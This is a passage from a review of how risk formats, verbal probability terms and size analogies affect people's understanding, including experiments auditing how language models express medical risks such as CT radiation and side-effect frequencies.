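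Experiments with a horizontal version, sometimes called the Paling chart, fit this arithmetic. In all five findings that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, people perceived a risk as larger on a logarithmic line than as a "1 in X" figure, which already makes small risks seem larger than other number formats do. The charts also showed other risks for comparison, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the scale from the effect of the comparisons. Freeman and colleagues recommend a linear scale that stops at a sensible maximum, with a description of the kind of person who would face that maximum, which at least lets the reader see what the top of the scale means.

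An assistant that writes only text can create much the same problem with an ordered list. In the asbestos trial, the table listed the school's risk last, below larger risks. If the table had continued down to risks of 1 in a billion, the school's risk would have been near the middle.

Patients usually see a medical test result beside a "standard range" and may take any value outside it as a sign of danger. In *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues added a mark further out, labelled "Many doctors are not concerned until here". They showed 1,618 American adults either a line with the standard range and this mark or one of three alternatives: the range alone, the range with labels such as "borderline high", or a colour gradient.

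The extra mark made slightly abnormal results seem less urgent for two of the three tests, a liver enzyme (alanine aminotransferase) and creatinine, which doctors use to check the kidneys. It generally made no difference for platelet counts. With the mark, far fewer people wanted to contact a doctor urgently or go to hospital. Reactions to results in the potentially harmful range did not differ significantly between displays.

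This is better evidence of understanding than most of the trials that compared one hazard with another, because the researchers tested both mild and serious results. A display that only reassured people should have made the serious results seem less urgent too. Adding reference points does not always help. A 2026 systematic review, *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, describes another experiment in which people judged urgency more accurately when they saw only the range to aim for than when they also saw the standard range.

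The wording of the harm threshold is still partly a judgment. "Many doctors are not concerned" resembles the acceptability claims that the 1988 manual warned plant managers against, though here the threshold concerns the patient's own result and should rest on medical evidence about harm. An assistant that invented such a threshold, or applied a general one to a patient whose creatinine had risen sharply in a week, could reassure someone who urgently needed a warning.

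### What people understand by "rare" and "common"

The European Commission's guidelines for medicine leaflets gave five terms fixed frequencies. "Common" and "rare" have the same values as on the Royal College of Anaesthetists' cards. A "very common" side effect occurs in at least 1 in 10 people, an "uncommon" one in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and a "very rare" one in fewer than 1 in 10,000.

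Most readers don't share these meanings. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, describe an experiment with 120 patients taking statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol:

| Word | Official meaning | Mean estimate from the word | Mean estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1% to 10% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
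| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Büchter and colleagues pooled ten trials and found similar gaps. On average, people who read "common" gave estimates 35 percentage points higher than people who read the number, and for "rare" the gap was 10 points. The ten trials came from only two groups of British researchers, but the existing evidence is enough to show that the official scale fails in English. In a survey of 1,003 English adults that Yang and colleagues cite, 81% thought a "common" mild side effect would affect more than 1 person in 10, which is the official meaning of "very common".

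The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages. An estimate of 18% for "rare" is at least 180 times too high, yet in the English survey only 6% of people considered a "rare" side effect likely or very likely. Many people may understand that a rare event is unlikely but not know what percentage to write down. Even the patients who saw numbers gave a mean estimate at least 20 times too high for the rare side effect. A few very high answers can pull up a mean when nobody can answer below zero to offset them, as happened with the guesses about mushrooms.

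Putting the number beside the word helps only partly. In the experiment reported in *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read only "very common" estimated the risk at 74.9% on average. Those who read "very common, 40 out of 100" estimated it at 53.7%, still well above 40%. Yang and colleagues describe a trial with 339 people in which adding the official words to numerical ranges raised the estimates for every side effect, significantly so for four of them.

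These errors can affect treatment. In the trials that Büchter and colleagues pooled, people were more willing to take a medicine when its leaflet gave numbers. In the Covid-19 vaccine trial, adding the words "very low risk" after the number raised willingness. The two results are compatible because "very low" reassures people about a number, while "common" sounds alarming when it means 3 in 100. An assistant that copies "common" from a leaflet may therefore frighten someone even though the term is officially correct, whatever probability the model itself attaches to the word.

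### "1 in 200" and "5 in 1,000"

The figures 1 in 200, 5 in 1,000 and 0.5% are equal, but the first tends to seem the largest. In 16 of the 22 findings that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, people perceived a risk as greater or felt more concerned about it when they saw it as "1 in X". The reviewers rate this evidence as strong. Most experiments showed each person only one format, as Pighin et al. (2023) point out, just as someone sees only one format when an assistant gives them a single figure. The effect therefore doesn't depend on seeing the formats side by side.

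The direction of the effect may depend on the size of the risk. A 2025 experiment, *From numerical to empathy*, found that "1 in X" raised estimates of small probabilities but lowered estimates of large ones, although the second result was only just statistically significant. Ancker and colleagues illustrate the effect with a faulty example. They suggest that a risk of 1 in 10 may worry people more than a risk of 1%, but the first is ten times larger, so it should.

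The choice between percentages and rates such as "5 in 1,000" seems to matter less. Ancker and colleagues consider the evidence strong that the two produce the same perceptions, but later work gives some reason to doubt this. Freeman and colleagues found that numbers out of 10,000 made the risk from Covid-19 seem higher than percentages did, and suggest showing both for balance. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026) found that frequencies made side effects seem more likely than percentages did in three of four scenarios. However, participants could answer only in whole percentages, and one of the risks was 0.01%, so any answer above zero overestimated that risk at least a hundredfold.

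The "1 in X" format has a second drawback when an answer contains two risks, because the larger number then stands for the smaller risk. Dorset County Hospital lists the risk of a fatal cancer as 1 in 3,000 for a chest CT and 1 in 14,000 for a head CT. Few people could say how much those risks differ, but when they are written as about 33 and 7 in 100,000, the difference of 26 in 100,000 is easy to see. Benda and colleagues, in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (2025), found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from such rates than from "1 in X". Trevena and colleagues advise against using "1 in X" at all.

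Different denominators can mislead even when neither rate starts with 1. UXmatters' *The Impact Number Formats Have on Judgment and Decision Making* (2011) describes a study in which people considered a disease that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people more dangerous than one that kills 24 out of 100, though the second is almost twice as deadly. Experiments that express the same risk with different denominators have had conflicting results. In one that Benda and colleagues reviewed, people were less concerned about rare side effects when the rate was given per 100 people than when it was given per 1,000, while another found no difference.

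An assistant also needs to state what the denominator counts. Trevena and colleagues describe patients who hear that fluoxetine, an antidepressant, carries a "30-50% chance of developing a sexual problem". Some think this means that 30% of their own sexual encounters will go wrong, when the doctor means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients will develop a problem. An assistant can prevent this misunderstanding by writing "of every 100 people who take it".

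The formats distort a risk in different ways, and the experimental evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others. The grades in quotation marks come from Making Numbers Meaningful.

| Format | Direction of error | Size of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change without absolute risks | Guesses of the absolute risk scatter widely, and benefits seem larger | Mean error of 16.1 points when guessing, 5.6 when recalling; 57% against 15% chose a medicine | "Strong" for choices; one experiment on guesses |
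| "Above average" or "below average" | Treatment seems more important above average, less below | Unclear | "Insufficient", because findings conflict |
| Personas of other ages and health | Depends on which personas appear | Generally small | One set of British surveys |
| Logarithmic scale with other risks | Risk seems larger than as "1 in X" | Same direction in 5 of 5 findings | "Strong", but the other risks may explain part of it |
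| Harm threshold on a test result | Slightly abnormal results seem less urgent; serious ones do not | Clear for two of three tests | One large experiment |
| "Common" without a number | Overestimate | 35 points above the estimate from a number | Ten trials by two research groups |
| "Rare" without a number | Overestimate | 10 points above the estimate from a number | The same trials |
| "1 in X" | Small risks seem larger, and differences are harder to calculate | Risk seemed larger in 16 of 22 findings | "Strong" for both |
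| Same risk with a larger denominator | Sometimes more concern | Unclear | "Insufficient", because findings conflict |

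## Experiments with analogies written to explain large and small numbers

Journalists and teachers explain unfamiliar numbers by comparing them with familiar things, such as a country's area with that of a US state. Researchers at Microsoft call these comparisons "perspectives" and have tested whether they help. They and others have also written programs that choose the comparison, as an assistant does when it explains a risk.

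### Numbers in the news

In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) had online workers write "perspectives" that put numbers from news articles in context, using ratios, ranks and changes of unit. For example, the 300 million firearms that Americans owned became "about one firearm for every person in the United States". The Marketing Society's *The power of context* gives two more examples: one million homeless people in Honduras were about 12% of the population, and 400 feet is about the height of a 40-storey building.

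The researchers then ran three randomized online experiments with more than 3,200 participants. Perspectives helped people recall numbers they had read, estimate numbers they had not read, and notice errors in numbers. *Improving Comprehension of Measurements Using Concrete Re-Expression Strategies* (Hullman, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reports gains of roughly 10 to 15% in recall and estimation. The gain in spotting errors makes sense. If a misprint turned 300 million guns into 3 billion, readers might not question the number alone, but ten guns for every American sounds wrong.

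These tests had right answers, unlike most of the experiments that compared hazards. But the researchers tried only a handful of perspectives, each written by a person for a particular article.

### Twice California or five times Georgia

Pakistan covers 307,373 square miles, roughly twice the area of California or five times that of Georgia. The Georgia comparison is more accurate: it is about 3% too low, while the California one is about 7% too high. But Americans grasp the California comparison more easily, according to Microsoft's account of research by Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein. Their 2018 paper, *To Put That in Perspective*, tested what makes one comparison better than another in experiments with more than 1,000 people. Comparisons that used familiar states and simple multipliers worked best, even when they were less precise, and the benefits for comprehension lasted six weeks.

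Goldstein gives another example in Decision Science News' *You probably underestimate the populations of Eastern states*. Describing a population as about the same as California's works better than calling it ten times Oklahoma's, even for a reader from Oklahoma. Rounding seems to help for a similar reason. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) found in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* that people who read round numbers in news stories later came closer to the precise values than people who had read the precise values.

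Americans underestimate the areas of nearly all US states, and they still underestimated areas when given a perspective. A reader who relies on the analogy multiplies their own estimate of the reference. Someone who thinks California covers 100,000 square miles, and reads that Pakistan is twice as large, will conclude that Pakistan covers 200,000, which is about a third too low.

This problem can be far worse with hazards. Many of the Americans who tried the vaccination web tool had greatly overestimated the chance of a serious reaction to a Covid-19 vaccine. If an assistant told one of them that another risk was "about the same as a serious vaccine reaction", the person's estimate of that risk could be thousands of times too high.

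### How a program picks an analogy

Hullman and colleagues built a program that restates weights, heights, lengths and volumes as multiples of everyday objects. It works roughly like this:

1. It starts with a store of reference facts. The researchers took 12,011 kinds of man-made object, removed those that were unfamiliar, floppy or hard to count, and kept 1,192 for which they could find measurements on Amazon or in data from Wikipedia.
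2. It finds a measurement in a text, such as 55 inches, and converts it to the unit of the stored facts.
3. It divides the measurement by the size of each object to get a multiplier. A writing desk is 42 inches long, so 55 inches is 1.3 desks.
4. It penalises each object for being unfamiliar, for varying a lot in size and for needing an awkward multiplier, then picks the object with the lowest total.
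5. It rounds the multiplier and writes the sentence.

Multipliers from 1 to 3 have no penalty, and those from 3 to 10 have a penalty of 0.1. At 10 the penalty jumps to 1, then rises by half a point for each further unit. Below 1, the penalty is 1 divided by the multiplier, so "half of" has a penalty of 2 and "a tenth of" has a penalty of 10. These penalties therefore favor objects slightly smaller than the thing the program is describing.

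The stored facts can be wrong. When the researchers checked 50 items by hand, 98% of the weights were correct but only 85% of the heights were. Their paper also includes an example of a bad analogy, which equates 55 inches with the length of 46 crayons. A standard crayon is about 3.6 inches long, so 55 inches is about 15 crayons.

Rounding can matter more for a risk than for the size of a desk. Hullman's program keeps the rounding error below 5%. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023) describes a program for amounts of money that rounds to one significant figure, so it labels any amount up to almost one and a half times the reference "about the same size". That is fine for putting a budget in perspective, but the same rule would treat the 48% higher risk of heart disease in men who smoke one cigarette a day as no difference.

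### Employing Texas over lunch

In *How Much is 131 Million Dollars?*, Chaganty and Liang (2016) describe an earlier program that could combine several facts in one analogy. It had 142 facts to draw on, such as the population of Texas, the yearly cost of an employee and the time taken for lunch, and it multiplied facts together when the result had the right units. For example, it could multiply a yearly cost per person by a number of people and a length of time to get an amount of money. It ranked the results partly by how familiar the facts were and how naturally they went together, and a neural network turned the chosen formula into English.

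The paper's main example equates $131 million with the cost of employing the whole population of Texas for the length of a lunch break. The sentence seems to be wrong by a factor of almost four, although its units are right. The program put the cost of an employee at $71,000 a year. Dividing that by all 8,760 hours in a year gives about $4 per half-hour, or $109 million for 27 million Texans, which is reasonably close to $131 million. But employees work only about 2,000 hours a year, so half an hour of work costs about $18 per person, or $480 million for the whole state.

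An assistant can easily make the same mistake with a risk. Dividing a driver's yearly risk of dying on the road by 8,760 gives the risk per hour of life, including the hours asleep. The risk per hour at the wheel is much higher.

The program also generated analogies for the statement that seasonal flu kills an average of 36,000 people a year. Its three highest-ranked formulas were a quarter of the deaths in the world in a day, five times the deaths in the United States in a day, and a third of Microsoft's employees. All three are about right. The second is the most useful for understanding the risk, because it implies that flu accounts for about 1.4% of American deaths (5/365). The Microsoft comparison may help readers picture the number of deaths, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to die. Dividing the deaths by a population of about 300 million would be simpler and would give an absolute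 risk of about 12 in 100,000 a year, though this average hides large differences by age.

Chaganty and Liang tested the program on 211 numbers from news articles. Most raters found its analogy useful for 94 of them, compared with 92 for a much simpler method that picked the fact closest in size. Neither method's analogy was useful for 56 of the numbers. The most common fault was that the analogy had nothing to do with the article's topic.

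### Analogies that people like

Hullman and colleagues tested whether people liked the analogies and whether the analogies worked. In one experiment, 120 people estimated the weight or size of objects such as a grand piano by moving a slider. Without help, their average error was 35%. When the program showed familiar objects of similar size beside the slider, the error fell to 28.5%. The estimated improvement was 8 percentage points in a statistical model that accounted for repeated answers by the same people. When the program gave a multiple of one object, such as "2.3 laptops", the error hardly changed.

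In an experiment with news articles, however, people liked both versions. On a 7-point scale, they rated an article 2.1 points more helpful with the similar objects and 1.9 points more helpful with the multiple. Similarly, most of the comparisons in the radiation experiment in Japan made people feel informed without improving their answers. The slider test may have been unfair to the multiples, because the number changed every time someone moved the slider, whereas a multiple in an assistant's answer stays fixed.

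Cao and colleagues measured only preference. They asked 62 people to imagine writing a news article and to choose one of three perspectives on a sum of money, or none. People chose a perspective that divided the sum by the US population 24% of the time, one from a list of objects that online workers had suggested 17% of the time, and one from a program that matched the topic of the sentence 24% of the time. They chose none 35% of the time, and in a follow-up some explained that the number was already clear. An assistant that adds an analogy to every risk would probably annoy some readers.

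### 1.4 skydives

Following the rules for a good size analogy can lead to a bad analogy for a risk. As an example, the table lists five possible references for the 10-micromort risk of a general anaesthetic, with Hullman's penalty for awkward multipliers applied to each.

| Reference | Micromorts | Multiplier | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem skydive | 7 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Marathon | 7 | 1.4 | 0 |
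| One day of ordinary life | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Six miles by motorbike | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Complications of the surgery itself | 140 | 0.07 | 14 |

The skydive and the marathon tie for first place. Almost everyone knows what both are, so familiarity hardly separates them either. A program that scores only size and familiarity can't detect that a skydive brings to mind falling out of an aeroplane, while a marathon brings to mind fit people doing something admirable. A nervous patient who hears that the anaesthetic is like 1.4 skydives may well put off an operation they need, and "1.4 marathons" could make the same risk sound almost healthy.

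The rules also rank complications of the surgery last, although they are the most useful reference because they could kill the same patient during the same operation. The assistant can avoid the awkward multiplier by giving both risks as counts: "Of every 100,000 people who have an operation, about 1 dies from the anaesthetic and 14 from complications of the surgery."

Preferring familiar references is particularly risky when the references are hazards. Cao and colleagues estimated familiarity from the number of people who looked something up on Wikipedia. That works for companies and budgets, but people also look up plane crashes and shark attacks, so the measure would probably favour the hazards people dread most.

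An analogy can affect how people feel about a number even when no danger is involved. Cao's three methods expressed $100 million as 30 cents per American, the cost of a high-end private jet or, in a sentence about defence cuts, 0.01% of the US military budget. The jet makes the sum sound extravagant, while the other two make it sound trivial. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, showed people that a scoop of ice cream has 137 calories, equal to about 11 minutes of running. A manager on the project had expected the comparison to use walking, since some people can't run, but the team chose running because survey respondents preferred it. Either version could suggest that people need to exercise to earn their ice cream, which is a bad message for someone with an eating disorder.

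Chaganty and Liang noticed that some of their analogies made a quantity seem larger or smaller than they had first thought, and suggested studying this further. Their program described what was said to be the largest building in Asia as having half the area of an average farm.

None of these experiments tested how dread or acceptability affects people's judgment of a risk. Riederer's analogies covered areas and populations, Hullman's covered weights and sizes, and Cao's covered money. Chaganty and Liang's nine basic units were length, area, volume, time, weight, money, people, cars and guns, so their program could count deaths but had no unit for a probability. Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Putting scientific results in perspective*, came closer to medical questions, but they studied effect size. They found that people can greatly overestimate how well a treatment works when they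 read only the average difference between groups.

### Analogies from language models

A current language model can produce an analogy in one step, without a fixed list of objects or visible penalties. It can therefore draw on a much wider range of comparisons, but nobody can look up why it chose a particular one, such as a skydive.

Recent research on analogies written by language models mostly concerns ideas rather than quantities. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026), ten models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, each wrote ten analogies for each of 902 text samples from collections of analogies and metaphors. *Teaching Through Analogies* (2026) compares 12 models at producing analogies for teaching. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the analogies on whether the pairing made sense, whether its parts corresponded and whether it would help a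 learner. Human annotators scored 45 analogies on the same points. Like the helpfulness ratings in Hullman's experiment, these scores are opinions about whether an analogy would help. *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025) does consider students' understanding, but of scientific concepts rather than the size of numbers.

Assistants can also get the arithmetic wrong. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, reports that leading models make mistakes in simple comparisons of size, fractions and scientific notation, even though they do very well on hard mathematics. An assistant needs these skills to tell whether 2 in 100,000 is more or less than 1 in 14,000. The survey partly reflects older models, and an assistant can use a calculator to compare the numbers, but a calculator won't help it choose between a skydive and a marathon as the analogy. There seems to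 be no published experiment in which people read a current model's analogy for a risk and then estimated the risk.

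## Audits of how language models express risk

No published audit seems to count or grade the risk comparisons in language models' answers. Such an audit would show how often an assistant expresses a CT scan's dose as a number of chest X-rays, what dose it assumes for one X-ray, and whether it also gives the chance of harm.

Three medical physicists at Monash Health, a hospital network in Melbourne, have noticed part of this gap. In a conference poster, *Talking risk*, Gutowski, Carrion and Badawy (2025) ask how well language models communicate radiation exposure and write that no current study in radiology investigates this. Their second poster, also titled *Talking risk* (2026), describes the gap again. Neither abstract gives results, and no full paper seems to have followed.

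Other audits of answers about scans grade each answer as a whole. Eminovic, Levita and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Multiple State-of-the-Art Large Language Models for Patient Education*, put 57 questions about CT and 64 about MRI to four models. Two radiologists rated every answer from 1 (very inaccurate and very likely to mislead) to 5. The models' average scores for CT ranged from 4.25 to 4.52. One of the worst answers, from Google's Gemini, warned a patient with a pacemaker about strong magnetic fields, which MRI scanners produce and CT scanners don't.

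Ratings like these can reveal an obvious error but easily miss a bad comparison. An answer could explain a CT scan correctly in five sentences, add that the radiation is "like a few chest X-rays", and still get a 4. The two radiologists' ratings also showed almost no agreement beyond chance, perhaps partly because nearly all the scores were high and so varied little. *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* reports patients' preferences instead of experts' ratings, but these don't measure the quality of the comparisons separately either.

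The available evidence therefore concerns skills needed to compare risks well, such as giving a number at all, converting between words and numbers, and reaching the same conclusion however the patient phrases the question.

### Answers about cancer screening

*Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an audit of risk numbers. The researchers wrote 18 questions about mammography and 18 about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. They asked each of three models every question 20 times, which produced 2,160 answers.

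The questions varied in how much the person asking seemed to know. On the benefit of screening, for example, the least informed version asked about "the advantage", a more informed one asked for a probability, and the most informed asked for an absolute effect. Raters scored each answer on two checklists without knowing which model or question had produced it. One, MAPPinfo, covers the general quality of health information. The other, ebmNucleus, focuses on what a person needs for a decision: numbers for benefits and harms, what each probability refers to, how good the evidence is, and what a positive test result means.

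Better-informed questions produced much better answers. But even with the best questions, ChatGPT and Gemini earned less than half of the possible points, and Mistral's Le Chat did only somewhat better.

The researchers then had 300 adults ask the same models their own questions about breast or prostate cancer screening. Half the questions had seven words or fewer. When people received no advice on what to ask, the answers earned about 17% of the possible points on MAPPinfo and 13% on ebmNucleus. The answers improved moderately when people received a short reminder to ask about the options, their advantages and risks, and the likelihood of each outcome.

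The 13% figure understates how well the models did. Participants had to find out about screening in general, while 18 of the 27 points on ebmNucleus depended on information about a particular test. MAPPinfo also gives points for features such as suitable graphics, which a text answer can't contain. The raters often disagreed at first, so a third rater settled many of the scores. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an early 2024 version of Mistral Large, all long superseded.

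The finding most likely to hold for newer models is that the answer depends on what the person knows to ask for. Someone who asks "is a CT scan safe?" probably doesn't know to ask for an absolute risk. Neither checklist has an item for comparisons with other hazards, so an answer could score well even if it compared the risk with something absurd.

### What models take "rare" to mean

Many patients first see a risk described in words in a medicine leaflet, and may ask an assistant what those words mean. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) simulated such questions by giving four models 800 prompts each in March 2025. The prompts asked about ten terms, including "rare", "common" and "very likely". Some were about a severe condition and others a mild one, and some included anxious language.

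The first experiment did not restrict the models' answers, and most answers gave no numerical meaning for the word. The last column of the table is calculated assuming that half the prompts were anxious.

| Model | No number, all prompts | No number, anxious prompts | No number, calm prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 94.2% | 91.8% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 91.0% | 61.2% |
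| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 42.8% | 19.0% |

Across the four models, anxious wording multiplied the odds of an answer without a number by 4.63, and a severe condition multiplied them by 3.25. The effect of anxious wording differed greatly between models. Such wording more than doubled the share of Claude's answers without a number but hardly changed Gemini's, because Gemini almost never gave a number. Answers to anxious prompts were also 69% longer and slightly easier to read.

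Leaving out the number isn't always a fault. If a neighbour calls a side effect "rare", no assistant can know what probability the neighbour has in mind. But in a European medicine leaflet, the word has an official range, and a good answer would give that range and say where it applies. The experiment counted only whether an answer contained a number, so its results don't distinguish careful explanations from evasive ones.

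In the second experiment, Jackson and colleagues instructed the models to give a single probability for each word. The table shows five of the ten words, with the models' average answers to calm questions about mild conditions. The column for people comes from a review of earlier studies.

| Word | Official European range | People | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
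| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10.0% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 17.6% | 10.6% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |
| Unlikely | None | 17.7% | 18.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 20.5% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 58.7% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Usual | None | 75.4% | 50.5% | 50.0% | 52.5% | 15.1% |

The four models' average answer for "rare" was 4.2%, or about 1 in 24. The official maximum is 1 in 1,000, so a patient who relied on the average would overestimate the risk by a factor of at least 42.

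For "common", ChatGPT's and Gemini's readings were closer to the average person's, but Grok's and Claude's were closer to the official maximum of 10%. Jackson and colleagues' conclusion that the models' readings were closer to lay people's than to the official ones is therefore too simple for this word.

Claude's figures are also inconsistent with each other. It gave almost the same probability for "common" (16.5%) as for "uncommon" (15.0%), and a lower one for "usual" (15.1%) than for "unlikely" (20.5%). It may have applied something like the official scale to some words and ordinary English to others. A patient who asked about two side effects on the same leaflet could therefore be misled about how likely each one is and how much the two risks differ.

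For 33 of the 40 pairs of model and word, the probability the model gave shifted significantly when the patient sounded anxious or had a severe condition. Asking the models for a single probability was slightly unfair, because the correct answer for a leaflet is a range, but that can't explain these shifts.

These errors could badly distort a comparison. Suppose a medicine has a "rare" side effect that affects 1 in 2,000 people, the same as the FDA's estimate of the risk of fatal cancer from a 10 mSv CT scan. If an assistant were given only the word "rare" and converted it to 4.2%, it would calculate that the side effect was 84 times as likely as the cancer.

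### From numbers back to words

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake of choosing a bad word for a good number. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested how well nine models choose words for numbers. Six were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), and the largest was OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The test imitates a common arrangement in which a statistical program makes a prediction and a language model explains it:

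1. The researchers chose a probability between 5% and 95%, and a number from 50 to 950 for the amount of data that supposedly lay behind it. More data means a more certain prediction.
2. They drew 100 values scattered around that probability. With little data the values were spread widely, and with a lot of data they were close together.
3. They gave the model the list of values and a setting, such as a patient's chance of cancer or a region's chance of a flood.
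4. The model chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

The calibration score, which has a maximum of 1, measures whether a model's phrases are in the same order as the probabilities they describe. A model loses points if it uses "likely" for a 25% chance and "unlikely" for a 65% chance. It also loses points for every phrase it never uses, because a model that used "likely" for everything would never get the order wrong.

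GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.78, one with 4 billion scored 0.70, and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion scored 0.18, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. GPT-5.4 also always produced the same phrase for the same input.

A model could put every phrase one step too high and still score well, because the phrases would stay in order. The researchers therefore also compared the models' choices with the probability ranges that experts assign to the phrases. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and most of the others by 24 to 41. On balance, all nine models overstated likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only one point.

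Because of the penalty for unused phrases, a model that carefully saved the extreme phrases for extreme probabilities would have scored lower than GPT-5.4. The lowest probability in the test was 5%. GPT-5.4 used all seven phrases and assigned them in regular steps, so it must have called a chance of about 5% "exceptionally unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one source of the expert ranges, reserves that phrase for chances below 1%. On a European medicine leaflet, a side effect with a probability of about 5% is "common".

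The test's range of probabilities also limits what it can show about medical risks, most of which are well below 5%. The risk from a CT scan may be 1 in 2,000 and that from a chest X-ray 1 in a million. Both are "exceptionally unlikely" on this scale, so even the correct phrase would obscure a 500-fold difference. An assistant comparing two small risks needs to give the numbers.

### Words for uncertainty

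The models did much worse at describing uncertainty. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. Most models chose a middling phrase such as "somewhat certain" regardless of how widely the values were spread. Scores didn't improve when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave the models the probability and the amount of data instead of having them work these out from the list. The models therefore seem to have trouble choosing the phrase rather than working out the statistics.

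Part of the low score comes from how the researchers defined uncertainty. They ranked the predictions by the amount of data behind them, but the spread of the values also depends on the probability. With the same amount of data, values around 5% lie closer together than values around 50%. When the researchers ranked the predictions by spread instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

The penalty for unused phrases probably lowered the scores too. Even in the least certain predictions, the standard deviation of the values was only about 7 percentage points. "Completely uncertain" is the wrong description if most estimates of a patient's cancer risk lie between 38% and 52%, but a model that never used the phrase lost points. The researchers say that some of the models' caution may have been appropriate.

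Even with these allowances, the results suggest that models may mislead people when comparing a well-established risk with a doubtful one. A model that calls nearly everything "somewhat certain" could describe the harms of smoking and loneliness with equal confidence. This is an extrapolation, because the test covered only the spread of a prediction. Whether loneliness causes early death at all is a different kind of uncertainty, which more data of the same kind would not resolve.

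### Numbers that never reach the summary

Doctors also use language models to write explanations for patients. In *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, Ahamed, Ash and Matthews tested whether ChatGPT keeps the risk figures when it writes these explanations. For each of six procedures, including X-rays, CT scans and chemotherapy, they uploaded a Harvard Health article for patients and a scientific paper. The papers contained 50 items that the researchers wanted to see in the summaries: 30 numbers, 13 side effects and 7 research findings.

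When the prompt asked ChatGPT only to explain the procedure's risks to an average patient in easy language, the summary included none of the 50 items. When the researchers named both files in the prompt and said that ChatGPT could include useful details from the paper, it included 47 items, among them 27 of the 30 numbers. The three missing numbers came from the papers on X-rays, CT scans and mammography, one from each. These are the three procedures that use ionising radiation, but three omissions are too few to show a pattern.

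When the researchers uploaded only the scientific paper, ChatGPT's summary still contained none of its numbers, so the problem was not simply that ChatGPT had overlooked the second file. The chemotherapy paper reported weakness in 95% of patients, fatigue in 90% and nausea in 77%, but the summary said only that patients "may feel very tired or weak" or have nausea. The request for easy language may have made ChatGPT more likely to drop the figures. But the prompt that named the files also asked for easy language, so a summary can use simple wording and still include numbers.

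The exact totals are less certain than the contrast between them. Ahamed and colleagues ran each prompt only once per model version, and a second person checked the scoring only for chemotherapy. They report 9 items for chemotherapy in the text but 12 in the tables. They date all the experiments to December 2024, but they repeated them with GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. Counting errors might reduce 47 to 44, but they could hardly explain the difference between 47 and none.

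The scoring rule would also be too loose for small risks. It counted a number as correct if it was within one or two percentage points of the original. That margin is reasonable for fatigue that affects 90% of patients. But if the original gave a fatal cancer risk of 0.05%, a summary that said 1% would pass, even though that is 20 times as high. A test of risk comparisons would need to limit the error as a proportion of the risk.

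Adding every available number would not always improve the summary. The 95% figure for weakness comes from one study, and a patient who receives different drugs may face a very different risk. The researchers did not test whether the summaries were clinically accurate or whether patients understood them.

If assistants drop numbers by default, readers may see only a risk comparison. An assistant could read that a scan delivers 10 mSv and carries a risk of 1 in 2,000, then write only that the dose equals "about three years of natural radiation" because that sounds easier. In the Japanese food experiment, comparisons like this made people feel informed but didn't improve their answers.

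### "Is it safe?" and "Is it dangerous?"

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested whether models' answers change when patients ask about the same evidence in opposite ways. They took treatments from 368 medical reviews and wrote pairs of questions, such as whether the treatment is safe and whether it is dangerous. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same summaries of clinical trials and asked them the questions.

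Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labeled each answer by what it implied about the treatment's effect on a medical outcome: higher, lower, the same or uncertain. Two answers counted as agreeing if they had the same label. Language models can give different answers to an identical question, so the researchers also asked the positive version twice as a baseline.

Answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, and answers to opposite questions agreed 72.0% of the time, so the wording reduced agreement by about 4 percentage points. A much larger problem is that the conclusions differed in almost a quarter of cases even when the question was the same. Not all of these differences were contradictions, because "lower" and "uncertain" counted as a disagreement, and the judging model presumably made some mistakes. Still, anyone who tests an assistant's comparisons should ask each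 question several times.

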